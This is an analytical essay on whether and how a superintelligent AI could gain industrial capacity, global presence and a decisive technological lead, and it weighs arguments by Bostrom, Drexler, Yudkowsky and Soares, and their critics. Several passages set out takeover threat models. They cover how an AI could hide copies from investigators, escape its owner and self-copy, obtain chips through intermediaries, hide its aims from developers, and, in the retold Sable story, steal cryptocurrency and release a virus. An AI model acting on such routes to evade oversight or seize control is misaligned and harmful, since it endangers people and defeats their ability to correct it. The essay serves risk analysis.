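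Binder expects regulation to slow the growth but doubts that it could stop the growth for good, because places that hold back would fall behind those that don't. If one US state bans the robots, the factories and their profits go to another state. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China soon has a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* illustrates how quickly a gap could open with two countries that start out equal and could each grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

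The argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a long delay. Cities compete for residents and businesses, yet many have restricted building for decades. A country would also have to believe its rivals were about to pull ahead, which may not be obvious during the slow first doubling. Competition would push governments and companies to build factories for themselves, so an AI would gain physical capacity only if its owners put it in charge or it took control.

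### What remains for molecular manufacturing

If ordinary robots and factories can make what an AI wants, it has less need of molecular manufacturing, since Bostrom argued only that an AI would want an efficient and versatile way to make things, whatever the method. How much less depends on how much capacity it wants. Suppose its factories double every year, and molecular manufacturing would take ten years to develop but would then supply almost any amount of equipment at once. Ordinary growth would multiply the AI's capacity by 100 in less than seven years, so if it wanted only that much, it would have no reason to wait for the new technology. Growing a millionfold would take 20 years, so molecular manufacturing would be faster.

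Even an AI with very large ambitions might begin with ordinary factories, because they could build the laboratories, microscopes and computers needed for research on molecular manufacturing. Forethought expects some technologies to advance quickly only after industrial growth has supplied the equipment for experiments. Its *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, places atomically precise manufacturing after self-replicating machines. If a larger industry shortened the research from ten years to six, an AI that started with ordinary growth could have molecular manufacturing sooner than one that pursued only molecular manufacturing.

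The energy limit would also apply to molecular manufacturing. Drexler's factory was supposed to copy itself in about 2.8 hours. To sustain that rate on sunlight while building its own solar panels, it would need panels with an energy payback time of about four hours. A square meter of good panel yields about 0.6 megajoules in that time, but even the thin plastic panels would take about 4 megajoules to make. The factory could grow faster by drawing on existing power plants until it had used up their spare capacity. After that, its advantage over ordinary industry would be much smaller than the 2.8-hour figure suggests, unless it could also make far thinner panels.

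An AI might still want molecular manufacturing first if it had to avoid attention. Ordinary industry needs land, mines, power lines and thousands of suppliers, so neighbors and governments would notice it long before it had doubled many times. A desktop factory would be much easier to hide at first. But the AI would have to develop it in whatever laboratories it could use secretly, without the industry that could speed up the research.

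## Global presence

An automated industry that kept doubling would soon need land, energy and minerals in many countries, so an AI that directed it might have machines across much of the world. But "global presence" can also mean several other things, some much easier to get than others.

### Four meanings

An AI could have a global presence in four senses. People everywhere could use it. It could run on computers in many places. It could act physically in many places, through machines or through people who follow its instructions. Or it could have authority in many places, so that what it decides normally happens there. An AI can have any of the first three without having the next.

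An AI service could have a billion users across every continent and still run in only four data centers, all in one country. Users in Kenya and Brazil would get answers within a second, but the AI would run in neither country, and its owner could end the service in both with one order.

A chess program on a hundred million phones runs in nearly every country, and nobody could easily delete all the copies, but it can only move pieces on a screen. A delivery company with robot vans in 100 countries can move parcels in all of them, though it needs each government's permission to use the roads, and the police can impound its vans.

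A superintelligent AI could have global authority without having machines everywhere. Bostrom notes that a singleton could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, and that a superintelligent one might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life. People, companies and governments would then do nearly all the physical work. The AI would still need a way to detect and stop serious threats, perhaps through human police.

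Global presence in the strict sense requires sensing, computing and acting in most parts of the world, but not authority there.

### Why an AI might want to spread

Instrumental convergence gives an AI with a broad goal a reason to extend its reach wherever this helps with the goal. One benefit is protection against loss. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of losing any given site in a year, through fire, war or a shutdown. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing three sites in the same year is

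0.05³ = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. But distance alone doesn't make the losses independent. If one company owns all three sites and there is a 2% chance that it shuts everything down, the AI's chance of losing everything is slightly over 2%, and a hundred more sites with the same owner would not bring it below 2%. The AI would need sites with different owners, preferably under different governments.

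A backup that isn't running needs memory but hardly any electricity, although somebody or something has to start it again. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an imagined economy of "ems", computer emulations of human brains, and estimates that they could afford to store a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of time as they experience it.

A global presence would also give an AI information, though it can learn a lot from far away. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia with commercial satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and could tell that some fans were turning, because the fans left colored ghosts in one image. An AI with money could buy the same images, but it would need its own sensors, or people who report to it, to find out what happens indoors.

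Minerals and good sites for solar farms are spread around the world, but trade often makes direct presence unnecessary. Japan imports nearly all its oil without governing the countries that produce it, and an AI could buy Chilean copper in the same way. Owning a mine would be more valuable to the AI if sellers refused to deal with it.

An AI might also want to watch for rivals. Satellites can spot a large data center but not a better algorithm running on ordinary office computers. To notice such an algorithm in time, the AI would need access to the people or computers involved. Bostrom lists better surveillance among the technologies that could help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form one that relies on strong central control.

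### Why it might stay in a few places

Each new site needs chips, electricity and maintenance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the sites that train and run the most advanced models as warehouses of specialized chips that use as much power as small cities. One copy of a model needs only a fraction of such a site. But if an AI has enough chips for 100 copies, spreading the copies over 100 cities won't let it do more thinking, and will make it harder for them to work together.

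For an AI in hiding, more copies also mean more chances of discovery. If investigators have a 1% chance of finding each copy in a given month, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one of 100 copies is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. If one captured copy shows them how to recognize the rest, the AI may be less safe with 100 copies than with one. If it doesn't, the 100 copies are much safer, because the investigators are very unlikely to find them all.

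Heat makes large operations especially hard to hide. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a study of planet-sized computers, notes that even a very advanced civilization has to get rid of waste heat, which might give it away. Cottier and Bye applied the same principle on a small scale when they used the cooling capacity of the rooftop units to estimate how much computing equipment the buildings hold.

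Copies may also stop working toward the same end. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's argument that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. This is plausible if the goal concerns the outside world. Two copies with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible have no reason to come into conflict. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they become competitors as soon as there is only enough hardware for one.

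Even copies that agree about the goal may disagree about how to reach it, because they learn different things after they separate. One might sign a contract with a supplier while another, having heard bad news about that supplier, cancels all dealings with it. A copy on somebody else's computer is also under the owner's control. Hanson expects most ems to fear "mind-theft", in which a thief copies a mind to enslave it or learn its secrets.

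An AI that operates openly in 50 countries has to comply with 50 sets of laws, and a court in any of those countries could order an inspection or seize equipment. But a ban in one country would still leave it the other 49. Operating openly in many countries therefore protects an AI against a complete shutdown but makes it harder to keep a secret.

### Seventeen minutes to the other side of the world

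Optical fibers carry signals at about 70% of the speed of light, according to Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, or about 210,000 kilometers per second. The farthest point on the Earth's surface is about 20,000 kilometers away, so a message through a direct fiber takes

20,000 / 210,000 ≈ 0.095 seconds,

or about 100 milliseconds. A person would hardly notice this. To a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, it would feel like 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and an answer would take another 17 minutes to come back. Radio could cut the delay by up to 30%, but nothing could cut it further along that route, because no signal travels faster than light.

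The last column of the table shows how close two minds must be for a message and its reply to take no more than two subjective seconds in total.

| Thinking speed (human = 1) | One-way delay over 20,000 km of fiber, in subjective time | Greatest distance for a reply within two subjective seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 210,000 km |
| 1,000 | 1.7 minutes | 210 km |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 21 km |
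| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 210 m |

Keith Henson proposed the two-second limit in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. Assuming signals travel at the full speed of light, he calculated that minds a million times faster than ours would have to live within 300 meters of each other to converse. Hanson uses a stricter test, which requires the delay to be shorter than the mind's reaction time. He concludes that minds running at 1,000 times human speed can meet naturally only within 15 kilometers.

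These delays are a much smaller problem for controlling machines, because the machines themselves are slow. A signal takes about 0.2 seconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth and return, which is close to a person's reaction time. An AI that needed almost no time to decide could therefore steer a truck there about as promptly as a driver in the cab. Where this is too slow, a simple local device can take over, such as a car's airbag control unit, which has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. An AI could thus act all over the world while it did its thinking in one city.

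A distant AI would be at a disadvantage against an equally fast local AI, which would have more than half an hour of subjective time to plan while the distant AI waited for a single reply. To compete, the distant AI would have to put a capable copy nearby and let it make decisions.

### One mind or many copies

How far a single mind can spread depends on how often its parts have to exchange information. The human mind as a whole reacts within hundreds of milliseconds, and Sandberg calculated in 1999 that a mind working at that pace could extend over about 30,000 kilometers before communication delays slowed it down. For a mind working 10,000 times faster, the limit is about 3 kilometers.

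A stricter limit applies if the parts must exchange signals at every step. A neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, and a signal crosses the brain in about the same time. For a signal to cross a mind made of computers and fiber within about one cycle, the mind could be no more than 210 kilometers across at human speed, or 21 meters at 10,000 times human speed.

Sandberg suggested that organizing minds in layers could allow them to be larger. In the brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level systems step in when necessary. A worldwide AI could add further layers, each covering more territory and working more slowly. At 10,000 times human speed, its top layer would need over half an hour of subjective time for one exchange between opposite sides of the Earth, while its local parts kept running. Such an AI would be more like a company with a head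 office and distant branches than one person thinking.

The alternative is a population of complete copies that cooperate. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, lists two drawbacks. The work must divide into parts that can run at the same time, and communication between the parts takes more effort. A thousand copies can inspect a thousand mines at once, but they are much less help with a calculation in which every step depends on the one before.

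Bostrom imagined a billion copies that regularly update their memories, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour. For copies that think 10,000 times faster than people, an hour contains about 14 months of experience, long enough for them to form very different plans. Updating every second would reduce the gap to less than three subjective hours. But each copy would have to absorb a billion times as much new experience as it had gained itself, so the copies would need good summaries or a very quick way to merge memories.

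Henson and Hanson disagreed about whether communication delays would also break up a group's loyalty. Henson argued that the Roman Empire fell apart partly because its communications failed, and he expected very fast minds to split into small, separate cultures. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems* that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that many separate cultures exist today even though everyone can talk with little delay.

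Sandberg's 2018 paper offers a more precise test. An empire can't hold a province if troops take longer to arrive than the rebels need to prepare. Roman messengers were slow, but raising an army also took a long time. If minds become 10,000 times faster while signals through optical fiber travel no faster, a distant copy of the AI could plan a rebellion before the center heard about it. It could not build weapons that quickly, because factories would not speed up as much. The danger is greatest where a rebellion needs no new equipment, for instance if the copy can lock the other copies out of the computers it runs on.

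A very fast AI therefore has a reason to do most of its thinking in a few places. Hanson similarly told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that ems would crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while.

### Where people use AI and where it runs

In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, up from 16.3% in the previous quarter, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). That is more than 900 million people. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, the highest of any country, and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. In a blog post quoted by CoinGeek (2026), Microsoft put usage at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South.

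Microsoft estimates these shares from anonymized usage data from its own platforms. The data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The figures also combine many companies' products, so any single AI has fewer users. Still, AI clearly has users in most of the world.

AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries and companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

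Even the two leading countries, the United States and China, differ widely in the computing power of their largest data centers. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, or 1.7 times its present size. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would grow roughly fourfold over the same period.

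American export rules account for much of this gap because they restrict China's access to advanced chips and to the means of making them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. In September 2026, Huawei shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Countries that might have bought Chinese chips therefore still depend largely on American designs.

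A change in export rules could fairly quickly shift where the world's AI computing power is located. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It argued that China could then also build AI data centers abroad that compete with American ones.

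Some buyers get around the rules. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total and eight times the capacity of Horinger. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It suggests that a determined buyer can get a lot of hardware despite a powerful government's opposition, though these buyers were outside that government's territory. An AI would need money, intermediaries and a place to run the chips to do the same.

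### What commercial success would bring

An AI can gain a global presence without wanting one or having any desires. It can become widely used by being useful and available over the internet. It often then runs in several countries, because customers want quick replies and some governments want their citizens' data to stay in the country. Its developer doesn't have to own the data centers. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. If companies later sell AI-controlled robots and vehicles worldwide, the AI will also be able to act physically in many countries.

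But the copies of a commercial AI don't automatically form one worldwide agent. They work for different customers on unrelated tasks, and the company usually has legal and business reasons to keep each customer's data separate. A copy that reads hospital records in Madrid and a copy that steers a forklift in Osaka share no plans or data. To observe and act through all of them, an AI would have to get its owner to connect them or connect them in secret.

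An AI would also have to make a deliberate effort to remain present after its owner wanted to end the service. In tests, some AI models have managed to copy themselves to new machines. An escaped copy would still need electricity and chips for as long as it ran, so it would have to pay for them, steal them unnoticed, or find people willing to provide them.

Of the forms of global presence, authority everywhere is the least likely to come from sales alone. A company whose AI handles payments can refuse to serve a shop in any country, but a government can overrule it or license a competitor. People might choose to give an AI wider authority. Bostrom thought that support for a singleton could grow if the world needed one to prevent arms races, and that a catastrophe could speed this up, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But neither organization gained control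 over the great powers. An AI could do so only if the United States and China, which together have received about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022, each accepted its authority or were unable to resist it.

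## Superior technology in every area, and how much a takeover would need

An AI would need some advantage over the great powers to gain authority over them against their will. Writers on AI risk usually expect that advantage to be better technology, and in 2003 Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would probably develop every foreseeable technology quickly. But an AI could be much better than people at research in general without being ahead in every technology, and it might not need to be ahead in all of them to take over.

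### Skill, designs and equipment

"Superior technology" can mean greater skill at inventing, better designs, or better equipment in use. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, about a century before anyone built a comparable machine. He had the skill and most of the design but never managed to build it.

By definition, a superintelligence has greater skill than humans in virtually every field. It has better designs only in the fields where it has done the design work, and better equipment only where somebody has also built those designs and put them to use. That last step can be slow if the old equipment lasts a long time. Suppose an AI designs a cargo ship that burns half as much fuel, and shipowners replace 4% of their ships each year. After five years, only a fifth of the fleet has the new design, and the whole fleet burns 10% less fuel. An AI with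 its own robotic shipyards could replace the ships faster, but it would use steel and energy that it might want for something else.

In a short conflict, equipment matters most, because the AI can't use weapons it hasn't built. Skill becomes more important if the conflict lasts long enough for the AI to build what it has designed.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* that if scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop, it will eventually yield every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the technological completion conjecture. He counted techniques and institutions, including language and double-entry bookkeeping, as technology.

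The conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, and different technologies may provide the same capability. It could therefore be true even if nobody ever developed molecular manufacturing, as long as some other method could make the same things.

Bostrom takes the conjecture seriously because he thinks neglect only delays a capability. Researchers may reach it later by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the neglected route take very little effort. For example, sequencing a human genome once took a large international project, but a small laboratory can now do it in days.

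The conjecture could still be false. Some physically possible capability might be too difficult to achieve with any amount of work, or nobody might ever do the work needed to achieve it, even though research in general continues. Even if the conjecture is true, research might stop before such capabilities are achieved, for instance because of a catastrophe.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify who will obtain each capability, or when. Bostrom compares long-range forecasting to predicting a journey. We may know that a traveler will have arrived after five hours without knowing where she will be after one. Suppose that in 2040 an AI has the best power plants and a rival has the best batteries, and that by 2060 each has also obtained the other's technology. This fits the conjecture, but neither was ever ahead in everything. If rivals survive until they have all obtained every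 capability, none of them will be ahead in any. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it.

The conjecture therefore supports the claim that somebody will eventually have mature versions of most technologies. To conclude that one particular AI will have them all before anyone else, we would also need to know how far ahead it starts and whether it can stay ahead in every field.

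### Obstacles to leading in every field

Even a superintelligence has limited research capacity, because every copy needs a computer to run on. Suppose people work in 1,000 fields of technology, with 1,000 researchers in each, and an AI can do as much research as 100,000 people. It can do ten times as much research as people do in each of ten fields, but if it spreads its effort over all 1,000, it does only a tenth as much as they do in each, so people will probably stay ahead in most.

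With a hundred times more computers, the AI could outdo people tenfold in every field at once. But it would have little reason to work in fields that don't serve its goals, although its general advances, such as better materials and instruments, would improve some of those fields anyway.

Some technologies are already so close to a physical limit that an AI would have little room to get ahead. Large electrical transformers deliver more than 99% of the energy they receive, so even a perfect one would save less than 1%. An AI might make transformers smaller or cheaper, but it couldn't make them much more efficient than its rivals'.

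Other technologies have a great deal of room to improve. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998. It is a hollow sphere of diamond or corundum, a thousandth of a millimeter wide, that holds gas at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. Freitas calculated that the sphere could withstand a hundred times that pressure. It would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody can build one, and Yudkowsky and Soares think Freitas's exact design might not work. But an AI that achieved even a tenth of that improvement would be far ahead of present medicine.

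Companies and governments also keep secrets, and some practical knowledge is hard to obtain even for those who own it. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it tried to start again in the 2000s, it had few records and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was faulty until they discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients was essential. The people who first made Fogbank hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so an AI that had read all their documents would have faced the same problem. It might have found the answer sooner or designed a substitute, but it would have needed a laboratory to test either.

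Rivals may have similar AI. They can also learn from a leader's success, because once they know a method works, they don't have to search for one. They can buy a product and take it apart, or hire somebody who worked on it.

A lead in every area is fragile because one strong competitor in one field is enough to end it. If an AI has a 95% chance of leading in each of 20 fields, independently, its chance of leading in all of them is

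0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. For 100 fields it is 0.6%. These figures are too low if one general ability decides who leads everywhere, and in the extreme case the chance stays at 95% however many fields there are. How much a lead in one field tells us about the others is partly a matter of evidence.

### Uneven abilities in 2026

No AI system led in everything in late 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167.

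*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and materials science. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

Tests with clear right answers also give an incomplete picture of ordinary work, so Epoch AI gave AI models some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

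*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. These are serious weaknesses in an AI that is supposed to advance every technology. But the tasks come from one small research organization, and none of them involves building anything.

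Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for weaknesses in AI models by writing 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, and the same five models averaged only 86%.

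The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were random and spread evenly across questions, it would get a question right on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time, since 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70. It did so 92% of the time, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. These weaknesses are easier to work around once somebody has found them, but asking the model again won't reveal them.

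About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about what was in a picture, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on the stricter measure rose by 42 percentage points in mathematics and similar tasks, but by only 3 points in vision. On the first versions of the questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the models did the reverse.

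Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks. Some of the weaknesses are also disappearing quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the stricter measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%.

All of these tests measure present systems, not a superintelligence. The definition of superintelligence allows a few odd gaps in ability but not broad ones. The tests are more useful for predicting the order in which abilities will arrive. An AI might be superhuman at designing molecules while it still miscounts the bottles on a laboratory shelf. It would then need help from people or other systems to turn its designs into products.

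### Many services without a single owner

The world's AI systems might together surpass people in every technology without any one system doing so. Drexler (2018) called this possibility "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Each service performs a task that somebody wants done, using limited time and resources. AI development also consists of such tasks, so AI services can increasingly help develop new ones. AI then improves faster and faster, as in Good's argument, but this happens in a technology that many people use and doesn't require any single agent to improve itself.

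One of Drexler's examples is a translation system. Translating well requires a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and human motives, so the system could have superhuman general knowledge. But it only translates text and has no aims in the world outside the text, and it would be odd to say that its knowledge of chemistry amounts to having chemical technology.

Drexler also distinguishes the ability to learn from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and we call an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. One general learning method could produce a system that excels at organic chemistry and another that excels at ancient Greek, without either having to master both. Drexler doubts that training one system on everything is a coherent idea, since it is unclear what single reward would cover chemistry, Greek and tennis-playing robots.

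Developers have since gone further toward combining abilities than this suggests. GPT-6.2 can reason about mathematics, write software and design proteins, but people mostly give it separate, limited tasks, and it relied on specialized models for part of the protein work. Broad competence also doesn't give a system a plan to use all its abilities together, which is the more important part of Drexler's argument.

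Drexler accepts that many useful services will be agents, starting with self-driving cars. He warned of "nasty scenarios" if somebody let a learning system loose on the internet to make as much money as possible. But he expects people in charge to want several good options to choose from, because they won't want to give up their power. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about when people would want agents anyway, or how much the industry will concentrate in a few companies.

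If companies run by AI agents make more money than companies where people choose among options, owners will have a strong reason to hand those choices over to the agents. And if only two companies can afford to train the best models, the many AI services will have only two owners.

In a world like Drexler's, an agent that wanted power could buy services that would make it very capable, but its opponents would have the same services, so it wouldn't have much of a lead.

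### How large an advantage a takeover needs

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources, which can include money, territory and allies, large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI could have such a lead and still be behind in most fields. For example, if it could disable every other power's weapons and communications, being better at shipbuilding would not help its opponents resist.

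The researcher Kaj Sotala proposed a weaker condition in 2018, called a major strategic advantage. An AI has one if its lead is large enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe, such as ten million or more deaths. An AI that could start a terrible pandemic but couldn't keep a power station running would have a major strategic advantage, though not a decisive one. It might threaten to start a pandemic to win concessions, and might actually start one if its goal didn't require it to survive.

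How long a lead has to be depends on how fast the leader's capacity grows. Suppose two rivals build the same kind of industry at the same rate, but one starts earlier. The table shows the leader's advantage while both are still growing.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead needed for a 1,000-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times | 10 years |
| One month | 8 times | 10 months |
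| One week | about 8,000 times | 10 weeks |

If ordinary robots and factories double once a year, a three-month lead is worth very little, because a rival could make up for it by starting with slightly more industry. With very fast replication, the same lead could be decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI with molecular manufacturing could plausibly use a lead of only months to destroy all its competitors. They cite a calculation by Freitas that microscopic machines powered by sunlight could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in less than three days.

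Nobody has built such a machine, and energy would eventually limit its growth. Still, the table shows why molecular manufacturing is so prominent in arguments about takeover. It would let a small lead become decisive before anyone had time to respond.

### A takeover without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could develop molecular manufacturing, but they write that this guess "isn't critical to the argument" of their book. The book's takeover story deliberately leaves out any general ability to manufacture things with atomic precision. They add that a superintelligence would probably still have an overwhelming technological advantage.

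In *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Scott Alexander retells the book's story about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable escapes from its developer, steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and recruits human helpers. It then secretly releases a virus that causes cancer. People give it enormous computing power to look for cures, and it becomes fully superintelligent. It stops needing people once it has enough automated factories or invents nanotechnology, whichever comes first. Nanotechnology is therefore optional in the story, and most of Sable's early power comes from equipment that people built.

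Alexander objects to a different assumption, that a new technique suddenly makes one AI, Sable, much more capable than the rest. Many other writers expect competing AIs to improve gradually over several years. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, they should defend that claim, because it is where they and the moderates disagree. He prefers the scenario AI 2027, in which people gradually hand an AI control of the economy because doing so is profitable.

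An AI that people had already put in control of power grids, factories and armies might not need better technology than anyone else to take over. It could use equipment that its opponents also knew how to build, because its advantage would come from that control. Similarly, a palace guard can overthrow a king without having better weapons than other soldiers, because it is already inside the palace.

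### When the standard example fails

Critics of Yudkowsky complain that he used molecular manufacturing as his standard example for years, and that his conclusion hardly changed when people challenged that example. If the reason given for a prediction turns out to be wrong, the prediction should become less credible, even if it could still come true for another reason. Defenders reply that the example only illustrated what a superintelligence could do, and that a takeover needs only one workable route.

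Some simple arithmetic shows that both sides have a point. Suppose an AI has five possible routes to a takeover, such as molecular manufacturing, ordinary robots, cyberattacks, engineered diseases and political influence. If each has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or about 41%. If molecular manufacturing then turns out to be impossible, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The conclusion has lost some support but is far from refuted.

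The loss is larger if the failed route was the most promising one, which is likely if people chose it as their standard example. Suppose molecular manufacturing had a 30% chance of working and the other four routes had 10% each. Ruling it out would lower the chance that at least one works from 54% to 34%.

The routes are probably not independent, however. Perhaps every one of them requires the AI to hide its plans until it is too late to stop them. Suppose the chance of staying hidden is 20%, and each route then has a 50% chance of working. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only

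0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. Listing more routes would never raise it above 20%.

If molecular manufacturing fails, the reason matters more than the failure itself for judging other routes to a takeover. If it is impossible because too few reactions are reliable, we learn almost nothing about cyberattacks. But if it fails because every new technology needs years of experiments that people would notice, most of the other technological routes become less likely too.

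Yudkowsky and Soares compare the search for a workable technology to the history of flight, in which the many hopeless designs didn't show that airplanes were impossible. The comparison fits a takeover less well than it fits engineering problems in general. An inventor whose machine won't fly can usually try again, but an AI whose first attempt fails may reveal itself, and people may shut it down before it can try another route.

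### Whether anything could count against the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the outcome, because they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. Their essay is mainly about what AIs will want, and it would apply equally to a takeover with or without nanotechnology.

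They argue that if a theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none about earlier systems, nobody can test it in time. They write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares explain away this evidence by arguing that an AI trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever it wanted. The same reasoning could be used to suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of being a poisoner.

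Barnett and colleagues also reject a sharp line between AIs too weak to take over and AIs certain to succeed. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. If AIs pass through a similar middle stage, people will have time to notice problems and correct them, as developers have done with each generation of language models.

A commenter who signs as S.K. answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong. S.K. points out that no present AI could survive without people, so none would gain anything by trying to kill them. The lack of such attempts is therefore weak evidence about an AI that could succeed. S.K. also argues that gradual progress doesn't guarantee that developers will notice problems. In AI 2027, developers improve their AI through several generations but overlook one generation's hidden aims because they can't read its reasoning.

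S.K. is right that good behavior by an AI with no chance of winning is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had a good chance. But this also means that good behavior can do little to reassure anyone who already believes in the danger, which was Barnett and colleagues' complaint. Their Microsoft example is persuasive against the idea of a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable. It doesn't show that corrections made in the middle stage would still work later, since a company that obeys the law while courts can punish it might stop if courts lost that power.

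The claim that one AI would suddenly gain a decisive lead is easier to test than claims about an AI's hidden motives. If it is right, the leading company's advantage should start to grow as AI takes over more of the research. If rivals stay only a few months behind even when AI does nearly all of the research, a single sudden leader becomes less likely. In late 2026, released models showed little sign of a growing lead. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index and ahead of it in software engineering. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders might notice a growing lead only after some delay.
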